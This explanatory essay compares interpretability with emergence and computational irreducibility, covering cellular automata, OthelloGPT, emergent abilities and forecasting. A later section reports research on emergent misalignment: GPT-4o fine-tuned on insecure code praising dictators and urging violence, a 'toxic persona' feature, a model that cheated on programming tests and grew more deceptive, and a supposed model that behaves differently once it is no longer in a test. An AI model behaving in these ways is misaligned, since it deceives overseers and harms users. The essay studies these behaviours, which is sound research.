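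For the modular-addition network, the record covers 12,769 sums and more than two billion multiplications. The circle method replaces nearly all of it with one trigonometric argument that applies to every sum, plus a check that the network's clutter is too small to change the answer. A language model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would have a record of about 10²³ multiplications. Its parameters, at 16 bits each, total only 128 billion bits, so an explanation as long as the parameter file could still shorten the record enormously.

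This makes the optimists' task look less hopeless, since an explanation could add a great deal of understanding without being close to a billion times shorter than the weights. It also fits the recipe for a Go network, which is short to write down but takes just as much work to follow. But it doesn't make an explanation as long as a parameter file any easier for a person to hold in mind. And where a network has memorised unrelated facts, the record of them has no pattern to exploit, so checking that the network has stored what balloons are made of doesn't show that it has stored who is likely to be holding one.

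## Three meanings of emergence

People can shorten the record of a network's computation only where the computation has shortcuts. In one sense of the word, emergence implies that such shortcuts exist, and in another it implies that they don't. The third sense refers to unforeseen skills, whose computation may or may not have shortcuts.

### A few variables in place of many

A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and describing the position and velocity of each takes six numbers. But we need none of those numbers to work out that heating a sealed litre of air from 300 to 330 kelvin raises its pressure by a tenth. Temperature, pressure and volume are effective variables, which means we can use them to predict what the gas will do without tracking individual molecules. Replacing a description of every molecule with these variables is an example of coarse-graining.

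The slogan for this kind of emergence comes from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 article "More Is Different". He argued that someone who knew every law governing the parts of a system could still not simply rebuild the whole from them, because large collections of parts need concepts of their own. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) apply this idea to language models in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They argue that emergence need not be sudden, but requires at least a coarse-grained description that is shorter than the detailed one and still predicts what the system does. Their main example is a fluid, which we can describe by following every molecule or, much more briefly, by bulk quantities such as mass and pressure.

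This kind of emergence makes explanation possible. As Krakauer and colleagues point out, it is why engineers can build bridges without quantum mechanics. But a coarse-grained description answers only some questions. We can't locate a particular molecule from the temperature of a gas, and a coarse-grained description of a language model might let us predict whether it will refuse a request but not which words it will use.

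Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the word "emergence" for this sense. They require researchers to find effective variables inside the network and show that these variables predict its behaviour, because a network can perform well without them.

### When only running the system will tell

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life runs on an endless grid of square cells, each of which is alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three living neighbours. Everything that happens on the grid follows from these rules and the starting pattern.

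One pattern of five living cells, the glider, reappears every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. Once we know this, we can predict where the glider will be without applying the rule. In four million steps it will be a million cells away, unless it runs into something. Its position, direction and phase are effective variables, so the glider is emergent in the same sense as the pressure of a gas.

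The R pentomino also starts with five living cells, but it expands irregularly, scattering debris and throwing off gliders. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, asks whether it will grow forever. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out is to run it, and it settles down after 1,103 steps. Bedau calls a property like this weakly emergent because it follows entirely from the parts and their starting conditions, but we can derive it only by simulation.

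The definition doesn't depend on how clever or fast anyone is, or on whether anyone has found a shortcut yet. A perfect calculator would get the answer sooner, but it would still go through every step. If someone discovered a formula for the R pentomino, its fate would turn out never to have been weakly emergent. This makes weak emergence hard to prove, for much the same reason that it is hard to prove that no shorter program exists. There is a proof for the Game of Life as a whole. Its patterns can imitate any computer, so no procedure can tell for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle. But this doesn't prove that the fate of the R pentomino, or of any other particular pattern, is weakly emergent.

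In a later paper, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau equates weak emergence with computational irreducibility and allows that it comes in degrees. For example, some properties can be derived without simulation, but the derivation is too long to use.

Weakly emergent behaviour is hard to predict, and simulating it doesn't explain much either. Someone who has looked at all 1,103 grids knows that the R pentomino settles but may not know why. Bedau acknowledges that derivations by simulation can be too detailed and unstructured for anyone to understand how they work.

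But people can still find short laws by watching. Suppose we change Conway's rule slightly, so that a living cell survives only if it has exactly three living neighbours. Bedau reports that every starting pattern then quickly collapses into a few small remnants that stay still or blink. People can notice this after a little experimentation, without deriving it from the rule. It is a good guide to what will happen, but only a simulation can show exactly which remnants will be left. Similarly, interpretability researchers can discover a regularity through experiments instead of deriving it from the weights. The regularity may be short and easy to grasp, but it rests on the cases they have tried.

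*Strengthening Weak Emergence* raises a different problem with Bedau's definition, which also covers large-scale randomness. A meaningless jumble counts as weakly emergent if only a simulation could predict it. The paper's remedy is to consider how far we can compress the system's large-scale states as well. This brings the first two senses of emergence closer together, since a pattern can have a short description but take a lot of work to predict. Bedau's example is whether a random starting grid will soon produce a glider. In one of his simulations a glider was emerging by step 26, and in another none had appeared by step 115. A glider is easy to recognise, but in general we have to run the grid to find out whether one will appear.

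Philosophers also discuss strong emergence, in which a whole has causal powers that its parts and their interactions can't account for, even in principle. Bedau finds this "uncomfortably like magic" and says it plays no role in current science. Some philosophers take it seriously as an account of consciousness. But the debate about explaining what networks compute doesn't depend on it, because every output of a network follows from its parameters and input by repeatable arithmetic.

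### A skill that nobody foresaw

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined the emergent abilities of large language models as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and concluded that nobody could therefore predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Researchers dispute how often this happens, partly because the choice of score can make steady progress look sudden. The definition is about forecasting, so a large model's skill can meet it whether or not the skill has a short explanation.

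How suddenly or predictably a network improves does not determine whether researchers can explain what it has learned. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition is one of the best explained, yet it improved suddenly on unseen sums. That improvement came during training, not from making the network larger. Researchers can also often forecast how much a larger model's average loss will fall without being able to say what the model has learned.

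A sudden improvement may also have an unremarkable cause. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that works only once a programmer adds the last piece. Its performance then jumps, but nobody would call the result emergent.

The philosopher David Chalmers cites Bedau approvingly but defines weak emergence differently. In *Varieties of Emergence*, he calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. A glider can be weakly emergent for Chalmers because it may well surprise someone who has only read Conway's rule, but it isn't for Bedau because its path is easy to work out. People also stop being surprised once they have seen a few gliders, even though the gliders themselves haven't changed.

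### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. A new disc captures any unbroken line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's discs, and every move must capture at least one disc. A player therefore needs to know where all the discs are to know which moves are legal. Researchers trained OthelloGPT, a transformer, only on lists of legal moves, without showing it the board or giving it the rules.

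According to Krakauer and colleagues, researchers found a representation of the board in the network's activations. If the network uses this representation to predict legal moves, that is a good example of coarse-graining. Many sequences of moves lead to the same position, and the legal next moves depend only on the position and whose turn it is. A network that relied only on the board would make the same predictions for any two games that had reached the same position with the same player to move.

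Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the representation causes the network's predictions. They also cite a study that found that the network's internal model is a large "bag of heuristics", which would make it less compact than the phrase "board model" suggests.

One such heuristic might be, "If a player has just placed a disc on A4, the opponent has B4 and the player has C4, then B4 becomes the player's." This is correct but covers only one case of the general rule about captures. Writing a separate rule for every starting square, direction and length of line gives about a thousand rules. A network that had learned these one by one would track the board correctly without containing anything that corresponds to the general rule.

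So the two findings don't have to conflict. The board could be a real effective variable even if the network updates it in a messy way. "It keeps track of the board" would then be a short, useful description of what the network represents, while a faithful account of how it does so would be much longer. Which one counts as the explanation depends on what someone wants to know. The board is enough to predict the network's legal moves, but finding the positions where the network makes mistakes probably requires knowing the heuristics.

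| Case | Do a few variables predict it? | Does prediction take a simulation? | Is it a skill that appeared unforeseen with scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure of a gas | Yes: temperature, volume and the amount of gas | No | No: twice the gas gives twice the pressure |
| Path of a lone glider | Yes: position, direction and phase | Only for the first four steps | No |
| Fate of the R pentomino | None that anyone has found | Yes, as far as anyone knows | No |
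| Moves the Othello network treats as legal | Perhaps: the 64 squares and whose turn it is | Not where it is right, since a real board gives the answer | No: the finding didn't involve scaling |

Calling a whole network emergent is misleading, as the last row shows. A network's correct answers may be easy to predict while its mistakes are not, and neither depends on the network's size.

### An automaton worked by hand

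Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, introduced the term "computational irreducibility" in the 1980s while studying elementary cellular automata, which are simpler than the Game of Life. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule specifies 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

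Under rule 146, a cell becomes 1 if it and its neighbours are 001, 100 or 111, and otherwise becomes 0. Here are three steps from a row of 21 cells, with only 0s beyond the edges. The gaps only make the row easier to read.

| Step | Row of cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 000 010 111 111 111 011 000 |
| 1 | 000 100 011 111 110 000 100 |
| 2 | 001 010 101 111 101 001 010 |
| 3 | 010 000 000 111 000 110 001 |

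The fourth cell, for example, starts as 0 with a 0 on its left and a 1 on its right, so its pattern is 001 and it becomes 1. The rule is easy to understand, but from most starting rows it produces what looks like noise. To find row 1,000, we would apparently have to write out nearly all the rows before it. Wolfram conjectured that most automata that behave like this are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method of finding a later row is much quicker than running the automaton. Nobody seems to have proved this for rule 146.

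In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether such automata become predictable if we describe them in less detail. For rule 146, they replaced each group of three cells with a single cell, which is 1 if the group is 111 and 0 otherwise, and looked only at every third step. In our example, row 0 becomes 0011100 and row 3 becomes 0001000.

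We can get the second of these from the first without working through the steps in between. Rule 128 makes a cell 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1, so it turns 0011100 into 0001000 in one step. The match is exact for every starting row and any number of steps because, under rule 146, three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row. A long stretch of 1s therefore loses exactly one cell at each end per step. Without writing out any rows, we can calculate that a stretch of a million 1s will shrink to 200,000 after 400,000 steps.

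Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained versions of 240 of the 256 rules, including rules from all four of Wolfram's classes of automata, which range from the most orderly to the most random-looking. They suspect they failed with the other 16 because they ran out of computing power. There are 65,534 useful ways to sort groups of four cells into 0s and 1s, and more than 4 billion for groups of five, so searching for a good summary can take a lot of computation.

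Some of the summaries they found are much more useful than others. If rule 146 starts from a random row, only one group in 512 is still 111 after three steps, and only one in 32,768 after six. The coarse-grained row soon goes blank, so the summary remains correct but captures none of the changes that continue in the cells underneath.

The most important test was rule 110, because it was the only elementary rule proved able to simulate any computer. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a predictable coarse-grained version of it, which depends on the fact that rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010. The resulting prediction is that 01010 won't appear after the starting row, which they call trivial. They got a more interesting result with a more complicated automaton that can also simulate any computer. A simple coarse-grained rule tracked three kinds of lasting structure in it, though this depended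 on how they filled in parts of the automaton's rule that its designers had left open.

Their earlier article, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, illustrates the logic with an artificial example: a row of cells that each contain a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128, and neither affects the other. The whole system is irreducible, but anyone who cares only about the digits can ignore the letters and predict the digits easily.

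So some of a system's large-scale features can be predicted with a shortcut even when its full detail can't. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of the complexity that matters in physics. But the predictable features may not be the ones people care about, and for rule 110 they clearly weren't.

### Does a network have shortcuts?

Park's essay *The limited upside of interpretability* applies irreducibility to AI. It argues that large future systems will resemble ecosystems and brains, whose behaviour depends on a huge number of interactions among their parts and with their environment. If so, the most efficient way to predict what such a system will do in an environment is to run it there. Park concludes that detailed interpretability may take an unrealistic amount of time and computing. Coarse-grained models could still reliably predict some things, but only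 a limited range of them.

The essay's main cautionary example is the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain. The essay blames the project's failure on irreducibility, but the critics it quotes from the time gave other reasons. One neuroscientist called the plan for large-scale simulation "radically premature", and the controversy centred on the project's decision to sideline researchers who study thought and behaviour. Those researchers work at coarser levels of description, which irreducibility does not rule out.

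Erik, a commenter on the essay, agrees that nobody will be able to predict a capable AI's exact actions without running it, but denies that this makes interpretability useless. We can predict that AlphaZero will win even though we can't predict its moves. If researchers found that an unfamiliar chess network was searching through possible moves and preferring positions that lead to a win, they could predict that it was a good player without running it. Similarly, they might find that a model checks whether it is still in a test environment and behaves differently if it isn't. Erik admits that this second example is unrealistically optimistic, but doesn't think irreducibility rules it out. Park replies that coarse-grained information is more promising, but remains somewhat pessimistic about finding it.

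Wolfram (2024), in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning*, reduces machine learning to minimal models built from simple rules and finds that even these can learn. He compares their learning to biological evolution and links both to computational irreducibility. According to the publisher's summary, he sees machine learning as less about hidden design than about "sampling complexity". This suggests that training may pick out some complicated process that happens to perform the task, in which case there may be no neat mechanism to recover. That may be true of many networks but not of all, since training found the circle method for modular addition.

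Whether irreducibility applies also depends on the process. Irreducibility concerns how the work of prediction grows as we look further ahead, but a single pass through a network stops after a fixed number of layers. A transformer with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion multiplications to produce one token, plus some for attention, whether the question is easy or hard. A person doing one multiplication a second would need about 250 years, but the calculation has a fixed limit, unlike the evolution of an automaton. A pass may still have no useful shortcut, though researchers would have to establish that by studying the particular network.

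In a long answer, by contrast, the model adds each token to the text before it computes the next, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 passes, each of which depends on the ones before. This process has no fixed limit, and it can run longer still if the model also reacts to people, programs or other models. Park's argument is mainly about such interaction, and it is much stronger there. Training is also a long chain of dependent steps.

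Suppose we ask a language model to write out successive rows of rule 110, and it does so without mistakes. If the rule has no shortcut, nobody can predict row 1,000 much faster than the model can write it. But we can still describe each step faithfully, briefly and in a way people can grasp: the model is applying rule 110 to the previous row. This description doesn't help us predict later rows faster, because the difficulty comes from rule 110 and not from a failure to understand the network. So even if a network's long-run behaviour is irreducible, the steps that produce it may be easy to explain. Irreducibility is a bigger problem for someone who wants a guarantee about everything the model will ever do than for someone who wants to know how it works.

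### Identical molecules, individual weights

The hope for a short description of those steps draws on the success of coarse-graining in physics. That success is harder to repeat with networks because their emergence has a different source from that of gases. Krakauer and colleagues use "knowledge-out" for emergence in physics and chemistry, where complicated behaviour comes out of many simple parts that follow the same simple laws. They use "knowledge-in" for emergence in organisms, brains, economies and language models, which absorb structure from a complicated environment that adjusts their parts one by one.

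Lillicrap and Kording's doubt about comparing brains with gases also applies to neural networks. An average over a gas's molecules is informative because the molecules are interchangeable, but a network's weights are not. The XOR network's output is h₁ − 2h₂, or 0 if that is negative. If we swap those two weights, so that −2 applies to h₁ and 1 to h₂, the output is 0 for all four inputs. The average of the network's six weights is 0.5 before and after the swap, so it doesn't show whether the network computes XOR.

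The same difference limits what we can conclude from cellular automata. Israeli and Goldenfeld studied automata in which every cell follows the same rule, and they argue that the large-scale behaviour is simple partly because a short program generates it. They claim that useful approximations exist, at least for systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules. A trained network has billions of different weights, and the training data that shaped them may be larger still.

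A system that absorbs knowledge can still have a short description. Krakauer and colleagues mention flocks of birds. Evolution shaped every bird, and each one is far more complicated than a molecule, but three tendencies account for how a flock avoids obstacles together: the birds keep their distance, match their neighbours' direction and stay with the group. At the other extreme, a network could match its environment detail for detail and neither have nor need a coarse-grained internal model, like the network that had memorised a telephone directory. We can't tell from behaviour alone where a language model lies between these extremes, because systems at either one can be completely reliable. Krakauer and colleagues therefore ask for evidence from inside the network, which they find suggestive but incomplete so far.

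Knowledge-in systems may be easier for people to understand. Physicists had to invent temperature before they could use it to summarise a gas, but if a network has absorbed its structure from the world, some of its effective variables may be ones that people already use, such as the squares of an Othello board. Researchers looked for a board inside the network because they knew how Othello works. Such knowledge gives them little help when a network relies on regularities that nobody has named.

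## Abilities and behaviours that nobody forecast

Networks sometimes acquire abilities and behaviours that nobody expected, and people then call the networks unpredictable. The word can mean a failure at any of four tasks: forecasting, before training, what a network will be able to do; predicting a trained network's output for a new input; explaining a behaviour after seeing it; and changing a behaviour on purpose.

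Researchers can fail at the first of these and succeed at the rest, as Nanda and colleagues did with their modular-addition network.

Failing to forecast a behaviour mainly hurts people who have to prepare for a model before it exists, such as developers and policymakers. It does not prevent researchers from explaining the behaviour later, because they study the finished network. But it can make the network's outputs harder to predict, since people usually test for behaviour they have already thought of.

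### Three-digit addition

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. One is three-digit addition, where Krakauer and colleagues report that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. A straight line through the first two results, with size on a logarithmic scale, would reach only about 32% for the largest model.

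Researchers have also misjudged why a model failed. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change of architecture.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they found mostly smooth improvement when they replotted results with continuous measures. In arithmetic, for example, if a model gets each digit of a k-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability pᵏ. When k is large, a steady rise in p can therefore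 look like a jump if only fully correct answers count.

| Accuracy per digit | All 3 digits right | All 10 digits right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 21.6% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 34.3% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 51.2% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 97.0% | 90.4% |

The first column rises steadily, but the last stays close to zero for a long time and then shoots up.

We can run the same calculation in reverse on the real scores. If every answer had three digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to accuracies per digit of about 22%, 43% and 93%. A straight line through the first two now overshoots, giving 116% for the largest model, so someone who had looked at single digits would have expected that model to add almost perfectly. The calculation is rough, because many of the sums have four-digit answers and a missed carry can spoil more than one digit, but it removes most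 of the surprise.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. On six of their tasks they also measured the loss, and found that it improved among small models whose scores were still flat. They did not think this resolved the question, because some multiple-choice tests also show jumps, and because the loss did not predict the model size at which scores would rise. The all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters, since an accountant cannot use a total with one wrong digit.

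### Jumps that a smoother score does not remove

Some thresholds remain when researchers use continuous measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters and compared them by training loss instead of size. On four tests of examination questions and mathematical word problems, every model scored no better than chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, the loss it would have if it guessed evenly among nine tokens. Scores then climbed as loss fell further. On two of these tests, they also tracked the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and found the same threshold even though this measure can vary smoothly. Another continuous measure, the Brier score, started to improve before the loss fell that far, though Du and colleagues argue that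 a better Brier score doesn't always mean a model is getting better at the task.

Models of different sizes followed nearly the same curve, so a small model trained for longer can reach the threshold too. This makes "emerges at 13 billion parameters" a poor description of an ability. The figure of 2.2 also depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens.

Training only one network at each size can also make an ability seem to jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40. They repeated the training with hundreds of random seeds, which set a network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. At many sizes the networks split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The share of successful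 runs rose gradually with network size.

Suppose the chance that a training run learns a skill rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% across five network sizes, and that successful runs score 80% and failed runs 0%. The average score then rises evenly from 8% to 72%. But someone who trains one network at each size might see scores of 0%, 0%, 80%, 80% and 80%, and conclude that networks gain the skill abruptly at the third size.

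The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring had not created them. The researchers also found a real minimum size. No run succeeded with fewer than three layers, and most runs succeeded only with considerably more.

Researchers found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a language model with 500 million parameters. They reset its final attention layer and its output layer to random values 80 times, then trained each copy on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies learned to answer in the required format and others did not. Every copy of the version with 1.5 billion parameters learned it. These were partial retrainings, because training a large model from scratch 80 times would cost too much. Nobody therefore knows how widely the largest models would vary.

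*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) connects this randomness to changes inside the network. It followed ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned the attention patterns that the task needed, which happened at different times in different runs.

Sudden changes like these are compatible with a smooth overall trend. If a thousand skills each appear abruptly, but at different points in training, their average rises almost evenly. A language model's training loss is an average over all the text it trains on, which is one reason researchers can forecast the loss much better than they can forecast any one skill.

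### Forecasts that have worked

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to forecast some skills from models that don't yet have them. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, makes a skill appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They describe a model's score with a simple formula:

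score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's training loss, B is the score at chance, E is the threshold, and A is the rate of improvement after it. The more examples the researchers used for fine-tuning, the higher the loss at which the skill appeared. They fitted a curve to this shift and extrapolated it to a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt. On four standard tests, the forecast threshold was within 0.1 of the true one.

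In the best cases, the method worked with models trained on a quarter of the computation that the skill required. That is useful, but the gap between two models can be much larger than fourfold. By Wei and colleagues' figures, the GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters took about 13 times as much computation to train as the one with 13 billion.

Knowing how a skill works can also help forecast when it will emerge. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds and recorded when each acquired the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that continues a pattern from earlier in the input. When the first head formed predicted the order in which the runs would acquire the whole circuit almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.977), typically 975 training steps in advance.

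The same sign failed in an artificial language where the first head was useful on its own. Howe had blocked the full skill in ten runs, but the head still formed in all ten. A rule based on more of the mechanism gave no false alarms. The results come from a single-author preprint on very small models, but they suggest that an explanation of one network can be used to forecast the behaviour of the next.

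Both methods need someone to name the skill first. Snell and colleagues need a set of test questions, and Howe needs a known mechanism. Neither would have helped with the following case.

### Insecure code and bad behaviour everywhere

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. When they then asked it about other subjects, the model praised dictators, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for the eradication of humanity, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

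To measure it, they had another language model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how well it fits with human interests) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but was still coherent. The share of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

As a control, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the model on almost the same insecure code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. So the code alone did not cause the misbehaviour, which apparently depended on what the examples implied about whoever was giving the answers.

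Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, call the result surprising because people describe the training ("producing insecure code") and the outcome ("being generally evil") with such different concepts. Surprise reported afterwards is weak evidence of what specialists would have forecast if asked beforehand. But unlike arithmetic, this effect had no standard test.

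Later work found the effect in other settings, but not in every model. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that researchers at Imperial College London produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, at higher rates than with insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it "far from universal" among 12 open models.

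The measurements also need careful interpretation. *Position* (2026) reports that 5.88% of coherent answers counted as misaligned after fine-tuning only on unusual aesthetic preferences, compared with 4.01% in an earlier study that used deliberately misaligned code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in the length of the training answers largely explained why a few good examples had seemed to cure the misbehaviour almost at once.

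### A villain among two million features

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o by using a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 2.1 million features.

1. They ran the model on questions that bring out the misbehaviour, before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their activation had risen.
2. They took the top 1,000 and added each one artificially to the original model's activations, to see which of them caused misbehaviour.
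3. They kept the ten with the strongest effect and looked at the texts that activated each of them most.

The strongest feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed the misbehaviour. The researchers could distinguish all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones by how much the feature's activation had risen. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

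Their explanation takes only a few sentences. A language model learns from its original training text to imitate many characters, including villains. Villains give bad advice, so a model trained further on examples of bad advice can easily fit them by strengthening a villain character. Villains also behave badly in other situations, so the model's behaviour changes there too.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a score for each answer instead of an answer to copy. They take this as a sign that the misbehaviour is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

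Other groups found similar directions by simpler means. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues averaged a model's activations over misaligned answers and over aligned ones, then took the difference. Adding this one direction made an aligned model misbehave, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them behave better. Turner and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter model could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent, so general confusion does not explain the effect.

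Nadaf tested whether the persona exists before fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B the same text twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. Since the text was identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, including code and sports, Nadaf summarised this difference with four directions out of a possible 5,120. The directions for different subjects overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would.

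He then fine-tuned the model while removing these directions from its activations. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to none, whereas removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%.

This is strong evidence that the directions matter, but it has two weaknesses. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the examples, so the experiment may have blocked that learning and not just its generalisation to other behaviour. Also, Nadaf's model did not show the contrast that made Betley and colleagues' result so striking, since it misbehaved slightly less often after fine-tuning on the original insecure code (1.8% to 5.2% of answers) than on the educational version (4.5% to 8.0%).

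### What the persona explains and what it leaves out

Anyone can understand the short sentence "The training strengthened a villain." The direction it describes is a list of thousands of numbers, which a computer can add or subtract but which means nothing to a reader. Researchers demonstrated the effects using the list, but people reason with the label "villain", which is less accurate.

For example, the label suggests that a misaligned model will behave badly in general, but not in which ways. Adding the toxic persona to GPT-4o produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. Wang and colleagues compared several fine-tuned models and found none with a pattern of misbehaviour matching any single feature. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models after training on 13 datasets,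 and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

The explanation also doesn't apply to every fine-tuned model. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) varied how much freedom fine-tuning had to change Qwen2.5. With little freedom, training on insecure code produced broad misbehaviour. As the freedom increased, both the misbehaviour and the use of the persona fell almost to zero. One interpretation is that strengthening an existing persona requires only a small change to the model, and that a model with enough freedom learns to write insecure code without it. If that is right, the persona explains the effect where it occurs, but a forecast would also have to consider how the training is set up.

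Domingues and colleagues still consider it an open question why narrow training generalises so broadly. Besides the persona account, some researchers emphasise the intent the examples imply, and others emphasise the training process itself. These accounts may be parts of one explanation, but they are hard to compare because so far each rests on different models and data.

Researchers could change the behaviour without settling this question. Wang and colleagues trained the misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 steps, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. Anyone could have tried either method without knowing about the persona.

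The toxic persona's activity gave a warning that ordinary tests missed. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the persona was already more active, although the model scored 0% for misalignment. The persona was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model scored 0% too, but further tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

So an unforeseen behaviour can have a short and useful explanation. In this case researchers found one within months, but they started from the behaviour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy, because they already knew what was wrong, could reproduce it readily and had questions that revealed it.

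They also ranked the features using only the training examples, without those questions. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, and a person can read 100 labels in a few minutes. But that person could not have told from the labels alone which features caused harm. Finding that out requires adding each feature to the model and measuring what changes, and someone must first decide what to measure.

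## How long and how faithful the circuits found so far are

Labelled features, like the 100 from GPT-4o, don't explain a model until researchers connect them into circuits. We can judge a circuit by the length of its description and by how much of the network's behaviour it reproduces.

### Many candidate features, few active at once

Researchers build many of their circuits out of features from a sparse autoencoder or one of its relatives. A sparse autoencoder works like this:

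1. It receives the activations of one layer at one token, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers.

2. An encoder calculates a strength for each of many candidate features, usually far more than the layer has units. Nearly all the strengths come out as zero.

3. A decoder multiplies each feature's pattern by its strength and adds up the results, to rebuild the original activations.

4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total strength. The penalty is what keeps most features at zero.

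In the earlier example with two units, "blue" is 1 and 1 and "dog" is 1 and −1. If a third feature, "song", adds 2 to the first unit and nothing to the second, activations of 2 and 0 could mean either "song" alone or "blue" and "dog" together. Both rebuild the activations exactly, but "song" has a total strength of 1 and the pair has 2, so "song" has the lower penalty and is chosen. This choice is usually right, because few texts are about blue dogs, but it is wrong for texts that are.

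The rebuilding is never perfect in practice. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the output of a model's blocks of units instead of reproducing its own input. Their largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active at each token. Its normalised error is 21.7%, where 0% would be perfect.

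A larger set of features can lower both the error and the number of active features without shortening the description. In *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed scoring autoencoders by description length instead. This is the length of the message needed to send a layer's activations to someone who already has the list of features. The message has to specify which features are active, how strongly, and what correction to make for the error. If the list is very short, the message has to combine many features. A list with one feature for every training example reduces this to a single feature, but its name is long and the list is no use for new examples. In a test on handwritten digits, line segments scored best by this measure, ahead of whole memorised digits and tiny fragments.

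For Claude 3.5 Haiku, this length is roughly 6,200 bits per token, before any correction for the error. Picking out 235 features from 30 million takes about 4,300 bits, and recording each feature's strength in 8 bits adds about 1,900. At 10 bits a second, a person would need about ten minutes to take in one token's worth, so researchers have to leave most of it out.

### Tracing a single answer

Anthropic's attribution graphs show how features led a model to one particular token. Ameisen and colleagues build them in five steps:

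1. Run the model on a prompt, with the transcoder's features in place of the blocks of units.

2. Add an "error node" wherever the features fall short, and keep the original model's attention patterns fixed. The altered model now gives exactly the same output on this prompt.

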